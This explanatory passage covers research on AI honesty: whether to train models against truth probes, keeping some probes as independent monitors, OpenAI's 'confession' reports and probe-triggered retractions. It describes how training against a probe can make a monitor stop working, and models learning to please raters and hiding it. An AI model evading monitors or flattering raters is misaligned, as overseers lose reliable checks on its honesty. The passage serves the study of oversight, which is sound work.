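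The main objection to training a model on a probe is that the probe becomes weaker evidence afterwards. Suppose a probe flags 30 of every 100 answers before training and three afterwards. The model may have become more truthful, or the probe may have stopped working on it, and the developer can't tell which from the probe's readings alone. A developer who kept the probe out of training would still have an independent check.

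Developers can train a model against some truth probes and keep others for monitoring. Prasad and colleagues never trained their model against the probes that flagged suspicious claims. At the threshold they used, at least 85% of the claims those probes flagged in the trained model's answers were false. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training. But two probes trained on similar data may fail together, so outside fact-checks on a sample of answers are a better safeguard. Where nobody can do such checks, the case for keeping truth probes out of training is much stronger.

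Another option is to train the model to admit its errors. In 2025, OpenAI described a method in which a model answers a question and then writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it did anything wrong. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. If the model has learned to please raters in its answers, it therefore gains no reward by hiding this in its reports. The method also doesn't use the model's activations as a training signal, so developers can still use probes as an independent check.

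Retractions in Prasad and colleagues' system are similar in that the model reconsiders its claims in a separate context, but a probe triggers the reconsideration. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the trained model corrected 22%, properly retracted another 36% and mishandled the rest.

A model's report on its own answer can reveal a shortcut that the model represents as a shortcut, but it is less likely to reveal a misconception. If the model represents as true the myth that a penny dropped from a skyscraper can kill someone, its honest report will be that the answer was correct, and a judge who believes the same myth will reward that report.
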